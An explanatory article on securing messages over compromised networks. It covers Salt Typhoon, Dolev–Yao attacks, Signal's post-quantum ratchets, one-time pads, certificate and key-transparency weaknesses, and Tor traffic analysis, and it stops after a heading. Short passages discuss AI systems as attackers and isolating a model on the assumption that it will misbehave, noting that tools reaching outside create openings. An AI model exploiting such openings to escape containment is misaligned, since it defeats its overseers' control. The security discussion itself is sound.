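# Secure communication over a compromised network, and what air gaps can and cannot guarantee for AI systems

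## What it means for a network to be compromised

Secure communication means exchanging messages so that outsiders cannot read them, change them unnoticed or pose as one of the correspondents. Nearly all of it now runs through mobile carriers, internet providers, undersea cables and data centres that the correspondents do not own. A network is compromised when someone other than its rightful operator controls some of its equipment and can copy, alter, delay or drop the messages passing through it, or forge new ones. This network adversary may be a state, a criminal group or a capable AI system.

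Encryption can keep a message secret even if the adversary owns every cable between sender and receiver. But the message is readable on the machines where it starts and ends, and the adversary may be able to reach those machines through the same network. Organisations with enough at stake therefore keep some computers off every network, though these computers are of little use unless people can still get data onto them.

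### The path of a message

Suppose one person texts another from a phone. The phone is a terminal, a device at either end of a communication. It sends the message by radio to a nearby mast, or over Wi-Fi to a home router, and so into the access network, which connects customers to their provider. The provider's routers read the address on each packet of data and forward it across the provider's high-capacity backbone, and often through several other carriers' networks. If the two people use a messaging app, the packets go to the app maker's server, which stores the message until the other phone collects it.

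Encryption can cover part of this path or all of it. Most apps and websites encrypt data between the terminal and the server, so the carriers can't read it but the company that runs the server can. With end-to-end encryption, only the two terminals hold the keys, so the company can't read the data either. An ordinary SMS has neither protection. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) that anyone who intercepts an SMS from inside a carrier's network can read it.

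A network adversary may control any stage between the terminals, from the mast to the server. The server counts as part of the network here because the correspondents control it no more than they control the cables. A compromised terminal is a separate problem, because an adversary there can read messages before encryption or after decryption, however strong the cipher is.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a group of Chinese state-backed hackers who broke into telephone and internet carriers around the world. The campaign became public in 2024 but goes back to at least 2021, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from twelve other countries joined. The hackers concentrated on major carriers' large backbone routers and the routers that connect carriers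 to their customers' networks. They reconfigured these routers to keep long-term access. In some cases they rerouted traffic or had a router send them a copy of it, and they used trusted links between providers to move into other networks. The hackers got in through publicly known weaknesses, and the agencies had seen no use of zero-days, which are flaws the maker has not yet fixed.

CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* reports officials' allegations that the hackers targeted nine US carriers, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, and took call audio and a large body of call records. According to CISA, the hackers reached the private communications of "a limited number" of people, all of them highly targeted. The call records covered far more people. These records are metadata, which shows who spoke to whom, when and how often, but not what they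 said. In Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), a senior FBI official described the hackers' access to the call records as unprecedented.

In December 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised people in senior government and political positions to assume that everything passing between their mobile devices and internet services could be intercepted or manipulated, and to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, such as Signal. It also advised them against using a personal VPN, a service that tunnels traffic through another company's servers, because this only moves the risk from the internet provider to the VPN provider. In a 2026 notice about phishing for messaging accounts, the FBI and CISA still referred people to this guidance.

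Officials disagree about whether the hackers have gone. Brett Leatherman, the FBI's top cyber official, described them as "largely contained" and "dormant" in an interview with CyberScoop, *Top FBI cyber official* (2025). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had "conflicting" assessments from the agencies and believed the group was "still inside", according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). These two positions are closer than they sound, since a dormant intruder still has access. In February 2026 another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, called the threat "still very much ongoing", CyberScoop reported. He expected the group to keep what it had stolen "in perpetuity", according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later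 attempts* (2026).

Outsiders have little means of checking whether a network is secure. AT&T and Verizon say theirs are, but Senator Maria Cantwell complained in a letter that they refused to give her the security reviews that would support this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, has meanwhile replaced the security obligation it imposed after the hack with voluntary agreements. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, called the old rule "neither lawful nor effective". CISA withheld for four years a report it had commissioned in 2022. According to CNA, the report found that attackers could readily compromise US networks from anywhere in the world.

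A person with a phone cannot settle any of this. The prudent course is to plan as though the intruders were still there.

### The adversary as the network

Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, asked which procedures for exchanging secret messages stay safe when an active "saboteur" sits on the line. The saboteur can obtain any message that passes through the network, hold it back, and put another in its place. He is also a legitimate user, so he and any other user can start conversations with each other. He cannot break the encryption. People usually summarize this model by saying that the adversary *is* the network, because correspondents hand him their messages and get back whatever he chooses to deliver.

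The model uses public-key encryption, in which each user X has two functions. Anyone can look up E_X in a public directory and use it to encrypt a message to X. Only X knows D_X, which reverses it, so that D_X(E_X(M)) = M. Now let A send B a secret M, and let B confirm by sending it back:

1. A sends B the message (A, E_B(M), B), which consists of the sender's name, the encrypted text and the receiver's name.
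2. B decrypts the text, encrypts it again for the named sender, and replies (B, E_A(M), A).

The saboteur Z intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with his own and forwards (Z, E_B(M), B). B follows the procedure and replies with E_Z(M), the secret M encrypted with Z's key, so Z can read it without breaking any cipher.

Putting the sender's name inside the encryption fixes this flaw, and Dolev and Yao proved that the repaired version is secure against anything the saboteur, Z, might do. They then added a second layer of encryption, which made the procedure insecure again even though it looks like an improvement. Z can take a reply that B sent to A and wrap it as the opening message of his own conversation with A. A then strips off a layer and sends him the rest. Doing this twice gives Z the message M.

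For procedures in which users only encrypt and decrypt, without attaching names, they found an exact test. Such a procedure is secure if and only if every message carries at least one layer of the correspondents' encryption and no participant, when replying, ever applies their own D without also applying their own E. B breaks the second condition in the example above. So does an authentication scheme suggested by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the pioneers of public-key cryptography, which shows that even experts can miss these flaws by inspection.

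Salt Typhoon controlled only some routers, and most of the activity officials have described is copying data. The Dolev–Yao model is useful because it assumes a much stronger adversary, who controls the whole network. A procedure that is secure against that adversary is also secure against anyone who controls less of the network, so nobody needs to find out which routers are affected.

The model assumes that the encryption is perfect, that nobody has tampered with the public directory, and that only X knows D_X. The last assumption requires that X's terminal is uncompromised. The theory also covers only the secrecy of M. The names of the sender and receiver are sent unencrypted, and Z can withhold any message.

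### Four goals

"Secure" can mean several things, and an adversary may defeat one of them while leaving the others intact.

- Confidentiality: only the intended people can read the message.
- Integrity: the message arrives as the sender wrote it, or the receiver can tell that someone has changed it.
- Authenticity: the message really comes from the person whose name it bears.
- Availability: messages get through, and systems work, when people need them.

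In the exchange between A and B, confidentiality failed for lack of authenticity, because B could not tell that the name on the envelope was false. Encryption alone does not guarantee integrity, since with some ciphers an attacker who cannot read a message can still change it in predictable ways. Availability differs from the other goals because cryptography cannot make the owner of a cable carry a message. It can also conflict with them: unplugging a computer helps keep its data confidential but prevents people from using it.

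### What has to be trusted

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Firmware is software stored in a machine's chips, separate from the operating system. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the component is trustworthy. For a private conversation between two phones, the base includes each phone's messaging app, operating system, processor and radio chip firmware, as well as whatever installs updates to them.

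Which components must be trusted depends on the goal. With end-to-end encryption, users no longer have to trust the carriers and the app's servers to keep message content confidential, but they still depend on them for availability. The components that must still be trusted with the content, such as the phone and the app, become the obvious targets. CISA has warned of spyware aimed at users of messaging apps, and SecurityWeek describes cases in which the spyware was disguised as the app itself. Much of CISA's 2024 guidance accordingly covers the phone and its accounts, recommending frequent updates, recent hardware and login keys that resist phishing.

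One way to check a distant machine is to have its hardware certify which software it is running, but the user must still trust the chip that does the certifying. The internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that most commercial systems of this kind cannot resist an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

### Two kinds of separation

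An air gap physically separates a machine or small network from every outside network, with no wired or wireless link between them. In logical isolation, the equipment stays physically connected, and software or configuration enforces the separation, for example through a firewall rule or a virtual machine. The two can look identical on a diagram, but logical isolation adds the firewall and the router to the trusted computing base, the set of components that have to be trusted.

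The Salt Typhoon hackers, among other changes to the routers they compromised, added their own addresses to the access control lists, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. These lists set which addresses a device will accept traffic from, but they can't protect against someone who controls the router and can edit them.

In 2024, T-Mobile's cybersecurity chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). A remote attacker cannot reconnect a cut cable. But this was an emergency measure on one system, and the rest of the network stayed connected, as a phone company's network must. A lasting air gap is harder to maintain, because people still need to bring in updates and take out results, and whatever they carry across is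 a kind of connection.

### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system can be the attacker. Rescorla judges current models very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and thinks the balance favours attackers for now. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations have only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, the companies made no specific commitments. Salt Typhoon got into the carriers through known weaknesses that nobody had fixed, so an attacker who could use AI to search many networks at once for such weaknesses, with little effort, would not need new methods.

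An attacker may also want to steal the AI system itself by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Rescorla puts the cost of training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Weights stored on a machine connected to the internet face the same risk as any other confidential file there. Even if the file is secure, a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Rescorla cites a case with over 3 million exchanges.

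Isolation may also be meant to contain the AI system itself. Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. The possible adversary then starts on the protected machine, rather than outside it as usual. One computer may need protection against both outside thieves and the AI system it runs. But operators also have a reason to weaken the isolation, because an AI agent becomes more useful with each tool they give it, and any tool that reaches the outside world creates an opening.

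Anyone who has to work with a compromised network faces three questions. Can they trust the channel, and if not, can they still make the message safe? Can they trust the terminal, when it is connected directly to the hostile network and few people can inspect what is inside it? What protection does disconnecting a machine add, given that someone will still have to move data in and out?

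## What encryption guarantees when the adversary owns every link

Suppose for now that the phones at both ends run the software their owners think they run, and that nobody else can look inside them. The adversary controls everything between the phones, as in the Dolev–Yao model. Encryption can still keep a message confidential and let the receiver detect any change to it, as long as both people hold the right keys. Getting the right keys is harder than encrypting with them, because the hostile network may be the only way to send them.

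### Agreeing on a secret in public

In the mid-1970s, anyone who wanted to use a cipher first had to share a secret key with the other person, typically by courier or registered mail. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed a way for two people to work out a shared secret while someone listens to everything they send.

SciLogs' *Public Key Cryptography* gives an example with small numbers. Alice and Bob openly agree on a modulus of 23 and a base of 5, then keep only remainders after division by 23.

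1. Alice picks a secret number, 4. She computes 5⁴ = 625 and sends Bob the remainder, which happens to be 4 as well.
2. Bob picks a secret number, 3. He computes 5³ = 125 and sends Alice the remainder, 10.
3. Alice raises Bob's number to her secret power: 10⁴ = 10,000, remainder 18.
4. Bob raises Alice's number to his: 4³ = 64, remainder 18.

Both get 18 because both compute the remainder when 5 to the power 4 × 3 is divided by 23. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 4 and 10. To get 18, she needs one of the secret numbers, so she must find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 4 or 10 when divided by 23. This is called the discrete logarithm problem. With a modulus of 23, she can try every possibility in a minute. With a modulus of 600 digits or more, no known method lets an ordinary computer finish in any useful time. Signal and most other modern systems use the same procedure with points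 on an elliptic curve, which keeps the public values down to 32 bytes.

If the eavesdropper also interferes, cryptographers usually call her Mallory. She picks a secret number, 6, and computes 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves remainder 8. She intercepts the numbers Alice and Bob send each other and sends each of them her 8 instead. Alice computes 8⁴, which leaves 2, and Bob computes 8³, which leaves 6. Mallory can compute both keys, since 4⁶ leaves 2 and 10⁶ leaves 6. From then on she uses the key 2 to decrypt whatever Alice sends, reads it, encrypts it again with the key 6 and passes it on to Bob.

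This is a man-in-the-middle attack, and Mallory carried it out without solving any hard problem. Alice has a secure connection, but it is with Mallory. The method guarantees that only the owner of the number Alice received can read her messages, so she needs some other way to find out who the owner is. Suppose for now that she and Bob did start with each other's real numbers.

### Keys that do not last

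An adversary who owns the network can record everything two phones send each other for years. If one key protected all those messages, stealing it would expose them all. The Signal protocol, which the Signal app and other major messaging products use, therefore keeps replacing its keys. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) describes the two properties its designers want from this. They want forward secrecy, which protects past messages if someone steals the keys later, and post-compromise security, which protects future messages after someone has stolen the keys.

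Forward secrecy comes from hash functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The phone uses a key, replaces it with its hash and deletes the original, so a thief who takes today's key can't work back to yesterday's. (Old messages that are still on the phone are another matter.)

Hashing alone doesn't lock the thief out again, because she can compute the later keys by hashing, just as the phone does. So the phones also attach fresh Diffie–Hellman values to their messages and mix each new shared secret into their keys. A thief who copied the keys on Monday doesn't know the secret numbers the phones picked on Tuesday. Engineers call this a ratchet, after the mechanism that lets a gear turn only one way. The Double Ratchet combines hashing with these Diffie–Hellman values.

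The ratchet shuts out a thief who steals the keys from a hacked phone and then only listens, but it can't shut out someone who owns the network and keeps altering traffic. The stolen keys let the thief forge messages as well as read them. If Mallory can alter traffic when the phones next exchange fresh values, she can substitute her own and stay in the middle. She then has to keep altering every message, because the first one that gets past her unaltered puts the two phones out of step, and they can no longer decrypt each other's messages.

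### Recording now, decrypting later

The discrete logarithm problem is hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve it quickly, along with the factoring problem behind RSA, the other widely used public-key method. Nobody is known to have such a computer, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. But an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it if one becomes available, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading the encryption later doesn't protect traffic already recorded. The Salt Typhoon hackers made routers send them copies of traffic, and an FBI official expects them to permanently keep what they took.

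The cryptographer Michele Mosca showed that some data will be exposed if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. If a hospital needs ten years to switch and must keep records private for twenty, some of its records will be exposed if such a computer is built within thirty years. Some experts see a significant chance of one between 2029 and 2031, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* (2026). Earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years.

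The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve quickly. The main standard for agreeing on keys is ML-KEM, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2024. Alice sends Bob an encapsulation key. Bob uses it to encrypt a fresh random secret, and only Alice's matching decapsulation key can decrypt the resulting ciphertext.

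The underlying problem is to solve a set of linear equations that contain small errors. Alice publishes a grid of numbers A and the values b = As + e, and keeps s and the small random errors e secret. Anyone could find s with school algebra if there were no errors, but nobody knows a fast way to find it when there are. ML-KEM gives the grid a regular structure, known as a structured lattice, to keep the keys short.

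The keys are still long for a text message. In the version Signal uses, an encapsulation key takes 1,184 bytes and the ciphertext 1,088, compared with 32 bytes for an elliptic-curve value. Signal's engineers didn't want to send that much with every message. If they sent it only now and then, Mallory could recognise the bigger messages and drop just those, leaving the phones stuck on old keys. In the solution Connell and Schmidt describe, the phone uses an erasure code to split the key into small chunks and sends one with each message. The code can produce as many chunks as needed, and any large enough set of them can rebuild the key. To stop the exchange, Mallory has to drop every message from some point on, which the users would notice.

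Signal's engineers simulated designs in which a phone starts several key exchanges at once. These designs produced new secrets more often, but the phone had to store the private halves of all the unfinished exchanges, so a single break-in exposed more messages. The engineers therefore chose a design that finishes one exchange before starting the next, and checked it with ProVerif, a tool that looks for attacks by a Dolev–Yao adversary.

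Signal's Triple Ratchet mixes keys from the old ratchet, which uses elliptic curves, with keys from the new one, which uses ML-KEM. An attacker has to break both to read any messages. The attacker also can't trick two updated phones into using only the old ratchet, because an authentication code covers the new ratchet's data and lets the phones detect if it has been removed.

Signal added post-quantum keys to the start of a conversation in 2023. Apple's iMessage added them to both the start and the rest of a conversation in 2024, and Signal announced its new ratchet in October 2025. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, counted 52% of human traffic on its network as post-quantum encrypted in 2025, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. By December 2026 the figure was 73%.

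These figures are about keeping traffic secret. Digital signatures, which prove who sent something, are moving to quantum-resistant methods more slowly. Schmidt, in slides on the protocol, lists the authentication in Signal's opening handshake as still relying on elliptic curves. It makes sense to protect secrecy first, because an attacker who records a conversation now can read it if she breaks its encryption in 2035, whereas breaking a signature in 2035 doesn't let her go back and impersonate someone in 2026. NIST will still stop approving the old methods for both encryption and signatures after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

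On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased versions of its Claude model, for the kind of problem ML-KEM relies on. The algorithm outperforms existing attacks only at enormous sizes. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than those attacks, which are themselves hopeless. Anthropic still said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to News' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026).

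CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who had seen the work in advance, recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption because breaking the old methods would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. They expect others to improve the attack but don't know whether the improvements will ever matter at practical sizes. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is.

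That week, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the transition, while a joint statement played down any immediate and widespread threat. Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* lists the NSA among the signatories of the joint statement as well. The two statements are compatible because even a distant threat is urgent if the defence takes years to install.

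According to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, another Claude model found a way to compromise HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, earlier in 2026, and NIST dropped it. The reason to trust any of these schemes is that many capable people have tried to break them and failed. AI systems add many new attempts in a short time, which may strengthen or destroy that reason. Combining two kinds of mathematics, as Signal does, protects against a break in one of them and adds little overhead. If someone breaks ML-KEM, Signal's users still have the protection that elliptic curves give them today.

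### Secrecy that does not depend on computing power

Everything described so far offers computational security, meaning that breaking it with known methods would take too long. Unconditional security holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon worked out when it is possible.

Alice encrypts a six-letter message with a pad of six random letters, shifting each letter of the message through the alphabet by the amount the matching pad letter gives. Bob uses the same pad to shift the letters back. Mallory intercepts the encrypted message. One pad would decrypt it to ATTACK, another to DEFEND, and there is a pad for every other six-letter string. All 26⁶ pads, about 309 million, were equally likely, so if Mallory tries them all, she gets a list of every possible six-letter message and no way to tell which one Alice sent.

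Shannon called this perfect secrecy. Formally, for every message m and every ciphertext c,

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

The left side is the probability of the message after Mallory has seen the ciphertext, and the right side is its probability before. Computers do the same with bits. Each ciphertext bit is the message bit, flipped if the pad bit is 1.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. For any ciphertext c, every possible message must have a key that turns it into c, or else seeing c would rule that message out. No key can turn two different messages into c, because Bob could not tell which one Alice meant. So there must be at least as many keys as messages, and a message of a million bits needs at least a million bits of key.

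The guarantee holds only if the pad is truly random, as long as the message, known only to the two correspondents, and never used twice. If Alice uses a pad twice, Mallory can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the pad, leaving the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to recover both. The Soviet Union issued some duplicate pad pages in the 1940s, which allowed American and British codebreakers in the Venona project to read parts of about 3,000 messages. A pad that a computer generates from a short key is not truly random, so it provides only the computational security of an ordinary cipher.

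A one-time pad does not protect a message's integrity. In the usual encoding of text, the characters "1" and "9" differ by a single bit. If Mallory knows where the payment amount appears in the message, she can flip that bit in the ciphertext, and Bob will decrypt 900 where Alice wrote 100.

Mark Wegman and Larry Carter solved this in 1981 with a method of authentication that is also secure against unlimited computing power. In a later and simpler form of it, Alice and Bob share two secret numbers, r and s, and again keep only remainders, this time after division by a prime such as 101. Let the message be the two numbers 7 and 12, and let r = 5 and s = 40. Alice computes a tag:

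7r² + 12r + s = 175 + 60 + 40 = 275, remainder 73.

She sends the tag with the message, and Bob recomputes it. Suppose Mallory knows the message and the tag and wants to change the 7 to an 8. She has to raise the tag by r², but she doesn't know r. The tag doesn't help her find r, because for every possible r there is exactly one s that would have produced 73. At most two values of r share the same square, so her best guess succeeds at most 2 times in 101.

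For messages of n blocks and a field of p values, one forgery attempt succeeds with probability at most n/p. Real systems use blocks of 128 bits and p of about 2¹²⁸. A message of 100 kB has 6,250 blocks, so the bound is 6,250/2¹²⁸, or roughly 2 in 10³⁵. A faster computer doesn't help Mallory, because she can test a guess only by sending it to Bob. The number r can be reused across messages, but s must be new for each one.

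If Alice sends Bob 100 kB a day for ten years, she uses 365 MB of pad for the messages and another 58 kB for the tags, at 16 bytes a day. If Bob writes as much back, they need a second pad of the same size for his direction. Both pads fit on an inexpensive memory card. No mathematical discovery, by a person or an AI, would let anyone read those messages, because the proof of secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard. But Alice and Bob need identical copies of the pads that nobody else has seen, so someone has to carry one copy to the other person, as the couriers that Diffie and Hellman wanted to eliminate did with keys.

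### Who vouches for a key

Most people communicate with websites and strangers to whom they could never deliver a one-time pad, so they depend on someone else to tell them whose key they have.

On the web, that someone is a certificate authority, a company that signs statements of the form "this public key belongs to this domain name". Browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. Generally, any of them can vouch for any site, so the security of a bank's website depends on the worst authority on the list as well as the one the bank chose.

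In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the Gmail connections of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had received the false certificate, nearly all of them Iranian. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in weeks earlier but had not disclosed it. The fraud was discovered because Google had built the fingerprints of its keys into Chrome, which warned a user in Iran, who posted the warning on a help forum. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within a month.

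An attacker who can redirect internet traffic can get a false certificate without breaking into the authority that issues it. Before issuing a certificate, the authority usually checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking for a random code to appear at a certain address on the site and fetching it over the ordinary internet. Networks announce which addresses they can deliver to, and other networks mostly accept these announcements. In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018), Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton announced false routes to domains they had set up themselves. The authorities' checks went to the researchers' "attacking" machine, which returned the right code, and five leading authorities issued certificates. The researchers estimated that the same attack would work against the vast majority of domains. In 2022 thieves used it on a supplier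 of the South Korean cryptocurrency service KLAYswap and stole close to $2 million.

Birge-Lee and colleagues proposed that certificate authorities check who controls a domain from several places on the internet at once, because a false route often diverts traffic from only part of it. Industry rules now require this, and since September 2025 authorities have had to refuse a certificate if too few of their remote checks agree. The minimum number of remote checkpoints rises in steps to five in December 2026.

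Checking a domain from several places before issuing a certificate helps against an adversary who controls some of the routes, but not against one who controls a cable that every route has to use. In 2023, the operators of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service hosted in Germany, found that someone had been intercepting its encrypted connections for up to six months. The interception took place directly in front of the servers, so a check from any location would have passed through the interceptor, and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt issued the interceptor valid certificates. The operators discovered the interception when one of those certificates expired without being renewed.

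### Logs, and the lie they cannot expose

Those certificates had been listed in public logs the whole time, but the jabber.ru operators hadn't been checking the logs. Google pushed for this system, called certificate transparency, after DigiNotar. Authorities record the certificates they issue so that domain owners can look for ones they never requested.

Messaging apps have a similar problem, since the company's server sends Alice's phone Bob's key and could substitute Mallory's. Several companies have built key transparency logs, which record every user's current key in a form that others can check. The log hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value is left, the root. Changing any key changes the root. Bob's phone can check that his own entry is correct, and Alice's can check that the key she received is in the log under Bob's name. Proving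 that a key is in a log of a billion users takes 30 hashes, about a kilobyte. In February 2026 Cloudflare (2026) opened a public dashboard for monitoring such logs.

All of this relies on everybody seeing the same root. Suppose Mallory runs the log, or has stolen its signing key, and keeps two versions of the log. She shows Bob's phone the version with his real key, and Alice's phone the version with Mallory's key under Bob's name. The proofs check out on both phones. Alice and Bob could catch her by comparing roots, unless she also controls every path between them. In that case, their messages pass through her under keys she supplied, so she can replace one root with the other. Asking a third person fails for the same reason.

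No protocol can fix this, because Mallory can make Alice's phone receive exactly the data it would receive if the key really were Bob's. Given the same data, the phone must reach the same conclusion whether or not the key is Bob's.

To escape this, Alice's phone needs to hold something from before Mallory took over, or from outside her reach. An app can ship with an independent auditor's public key and refuse any root the auditor hasn't signed. Mallory can withhold the auditor's signature but can't forge it, and if she does withhold it, a cautious app would stop working instead of accepting a false key. Alice then has to trust the auditor and whoever supplied the app. A single root carried on paper, outside the network, would also expose Mallory. She can never merge the two versions again, so she has to keep Alice and Bob apart for as long as she wants to go undetected.

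### Reading out the digits

Two people who know each other can skip the log and compare keys directly. Signal computes a 60-digit safety number from their public keys, 30 digits for each person. If nobody has interfered, both phones show the same number. In the example with Mallory's 8, Alice's phone would compute its number from 4 and 8, and Bob's from 8 and 10, so the two would differ. To make them match, Mallory would have to try around 10³⁰ keys to find one that gives the same 30 digits as Bob's.

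If Alice and Bob meet, one phone can scan a code on the other, and Mallory has no part in the exchange. If they don't, the usual advice has been to read the digits out over a call, which works only if Mallory can't imitate their voices. Spoken digits are unusually easy to imitate because there are only ten of them. In *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, Shirvanian and Saxena (2014) rearranged recorded words and converted one speaker's voice into another's, and listeners often failed to notice. Voice cloning software has since become cheap, needs only a short sample, and can run live. If Mallory owns the phone network, she has plenty of samples, and she only has to take over for the few seconds when Alice and Bob read out their numbers.

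A call is still better than no check, because Mallory has to target it, be ready at the right moment and make no mistakes in a conversation between people who know each other well. But AI makes each of these easier, and for someone a state wants to intercept, a familiar voice is no longer good evidence.

### How many paths have to be honest

Comparing keys in person works because it uses a path that Mallory doesn't control. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (Dolev, Dwork, Waarts and Yung, 1993) gives the number of paths that must be outside her control when Alice and Bob have several paths between them but share no key, and she has unlimited computing power.

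Suppose there are four separate paths, Mallory controls one, and Alice doesn't know which. Alice wants to send Bob the number 7. She picks a random number, say 5, and computes 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. She sends the results, 12, 17, 22 and 4, along one path each. Mallory sees one of them, say the 17. Since she doesn't know the 5, this gives her no information about the 7. If she changes the 17, the other three values still fit a single straight line, and no other line fits more than two of the four. Bob finds the line and reads off its value at x = 0, which is 7.

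The trick fails with three paths because a false line could also pass through two of the three points, and Bob couldn't tell which line was Alice's. In general, if Mallory controls t paths and messages go only one way, Alice and Bob need at least 3t + 1 paths, which means more than two-thirds must be outside Mallory's control. If Bob can reply, they can work out which paths have delivered altered data and stop relying on them. They then need only 2t + 1 paths, so a majority outside Mallory's control is enough.

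If Mallory controls at least half of the paths between Alice and Bob, Bob can't reliably tell which message is Alice's. With two paths out of four, for example, Mallory can imitate Alice sending a different message. Bob then receives one message over two paths and a different message over the other two, with no reason to prefer either. If Mallory controls all the paths, she can block Alice's message entirely and send only her own.

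Separate network paths are also less common than they seem. Two providers may rent fibre in the same cable, and the Salt Typhoon hackers allegedly targeted nine US carriers, so switching to a second phone contract may not avoid the adversary.

All these numbers apply to people who share no key. Once Alice and Bob have met and exchanged a key, they can protect what they write over a single path, even if Mallory owns it. She can still see that they are talking, and she can cut them off.

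## What the adversary still sees and can still stop

Even when Alice and Bob have the right keys, Mallory carries their messages. She needs an address on every packet to deliver it, and she can see each packet's size and when it passes. Traffic analysis means using this metadata to work out who is talking to whom, and sometimes what about.

### Tor and the observer at both ends

Tor is a network of volunteer-run relays that hides who is talking to whom. Alice's software picks three relays and wraps her data in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and passes the rest on. The first relay's operator can see Alice's address but not which website she is visiting, and the last relay's operator can see the website but not her address.

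Web traffic comes in bursts, so someone who can watch both ends of a connection can match the patterns without following the data through the middle. If 40 packets leave Alice's house, then 12 more two seconds later, and the same pattern reaches a website a moment afterwards, Alice is probably the visitor. Syverson, one of Tor's designers, writes in *Practical Vulnerabilities of the Tor Anonymity Network* that watching passively is enough to identify a connection with no false positives, and that an observer may need to see only its setup. Nicholas Hopper and colleagues write that an observer of the whole network can defeat most fast anonymity services by counting packets.

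Tor's designers knew this, and *Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004) excludes an adversary who sees the whole network from its threat model, the description of the attackers a system should withstand. To disguise the bursts, the relays would have to hold packets back or add many fake ones, which would make Tor too slow or too expensive for browsing. Fewer people would then use it, so each user would have a smaller crowd to hide in.

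Tor gives better protection against an adversary who controls only part of the network. If Mallory runs a tenth of the relays and Alice picks hers at random, Mallory runs both the first and last relays in about one connection in 100. An intruder inside several large carriers, as Salt Typhoon was, may see both ends of many more connections, because the traffic of many relays crosses the same few networks.

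The Tor Project has since criticised the original threat model for dismissing all attacks that match the two ends, regardless of their accuracy. Suppose one unrelated connection in 1,000 looks like Alice's. Mallory would then find about 50 false matches among 50,000 connections. If she can observe a second visit and the coincidences are independent, she expects only 0.05 false matches across both visits. A defence that makes matching less accurate therefore forces her to watch for longer, which protects someone who visits a site once better than someone who visits every day.

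### Mixes and cover traffic

In 1981 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a slower system, the mix network. A mix is a relay that waits until it has, say, 100 messages of equal length, removes a layer of encryption from each and sends them on in random order. Mallory sees 100 messages go in and 100 come out, and can't match them by size, order or appearance. Messages pass through several mixes, so one honest mix can still hide who is writing to whom even if Mallory controls the others.

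Many newer designs hold each message for a random time instead of waiting for a full batch. The average number of messages inside the mix is the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay. If 10 messages arrive per second and wait two seconds on average, each is hidden among about 20. If only one arrives per second, the average delay has to be 20 seconds to give the same protection.

Mallory can also note who was sending each time Bob received something. After a few weeks, Alice may be the only person who was sending every time. Cover traffic defends against this. Alice's phone sends dummy messages day and night, and when she has something to say, a real message replaces a dummy. One kilobyte a minute is only 1.4 MB a day, so this is practical for text. Video calls would require sending a video stream all day.

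Piotrowska, who works for Nym's developer, simulated these choices for the existing networks Elixxir, HOPR and Nym in *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator* (2021).

### The anonymity trilemma

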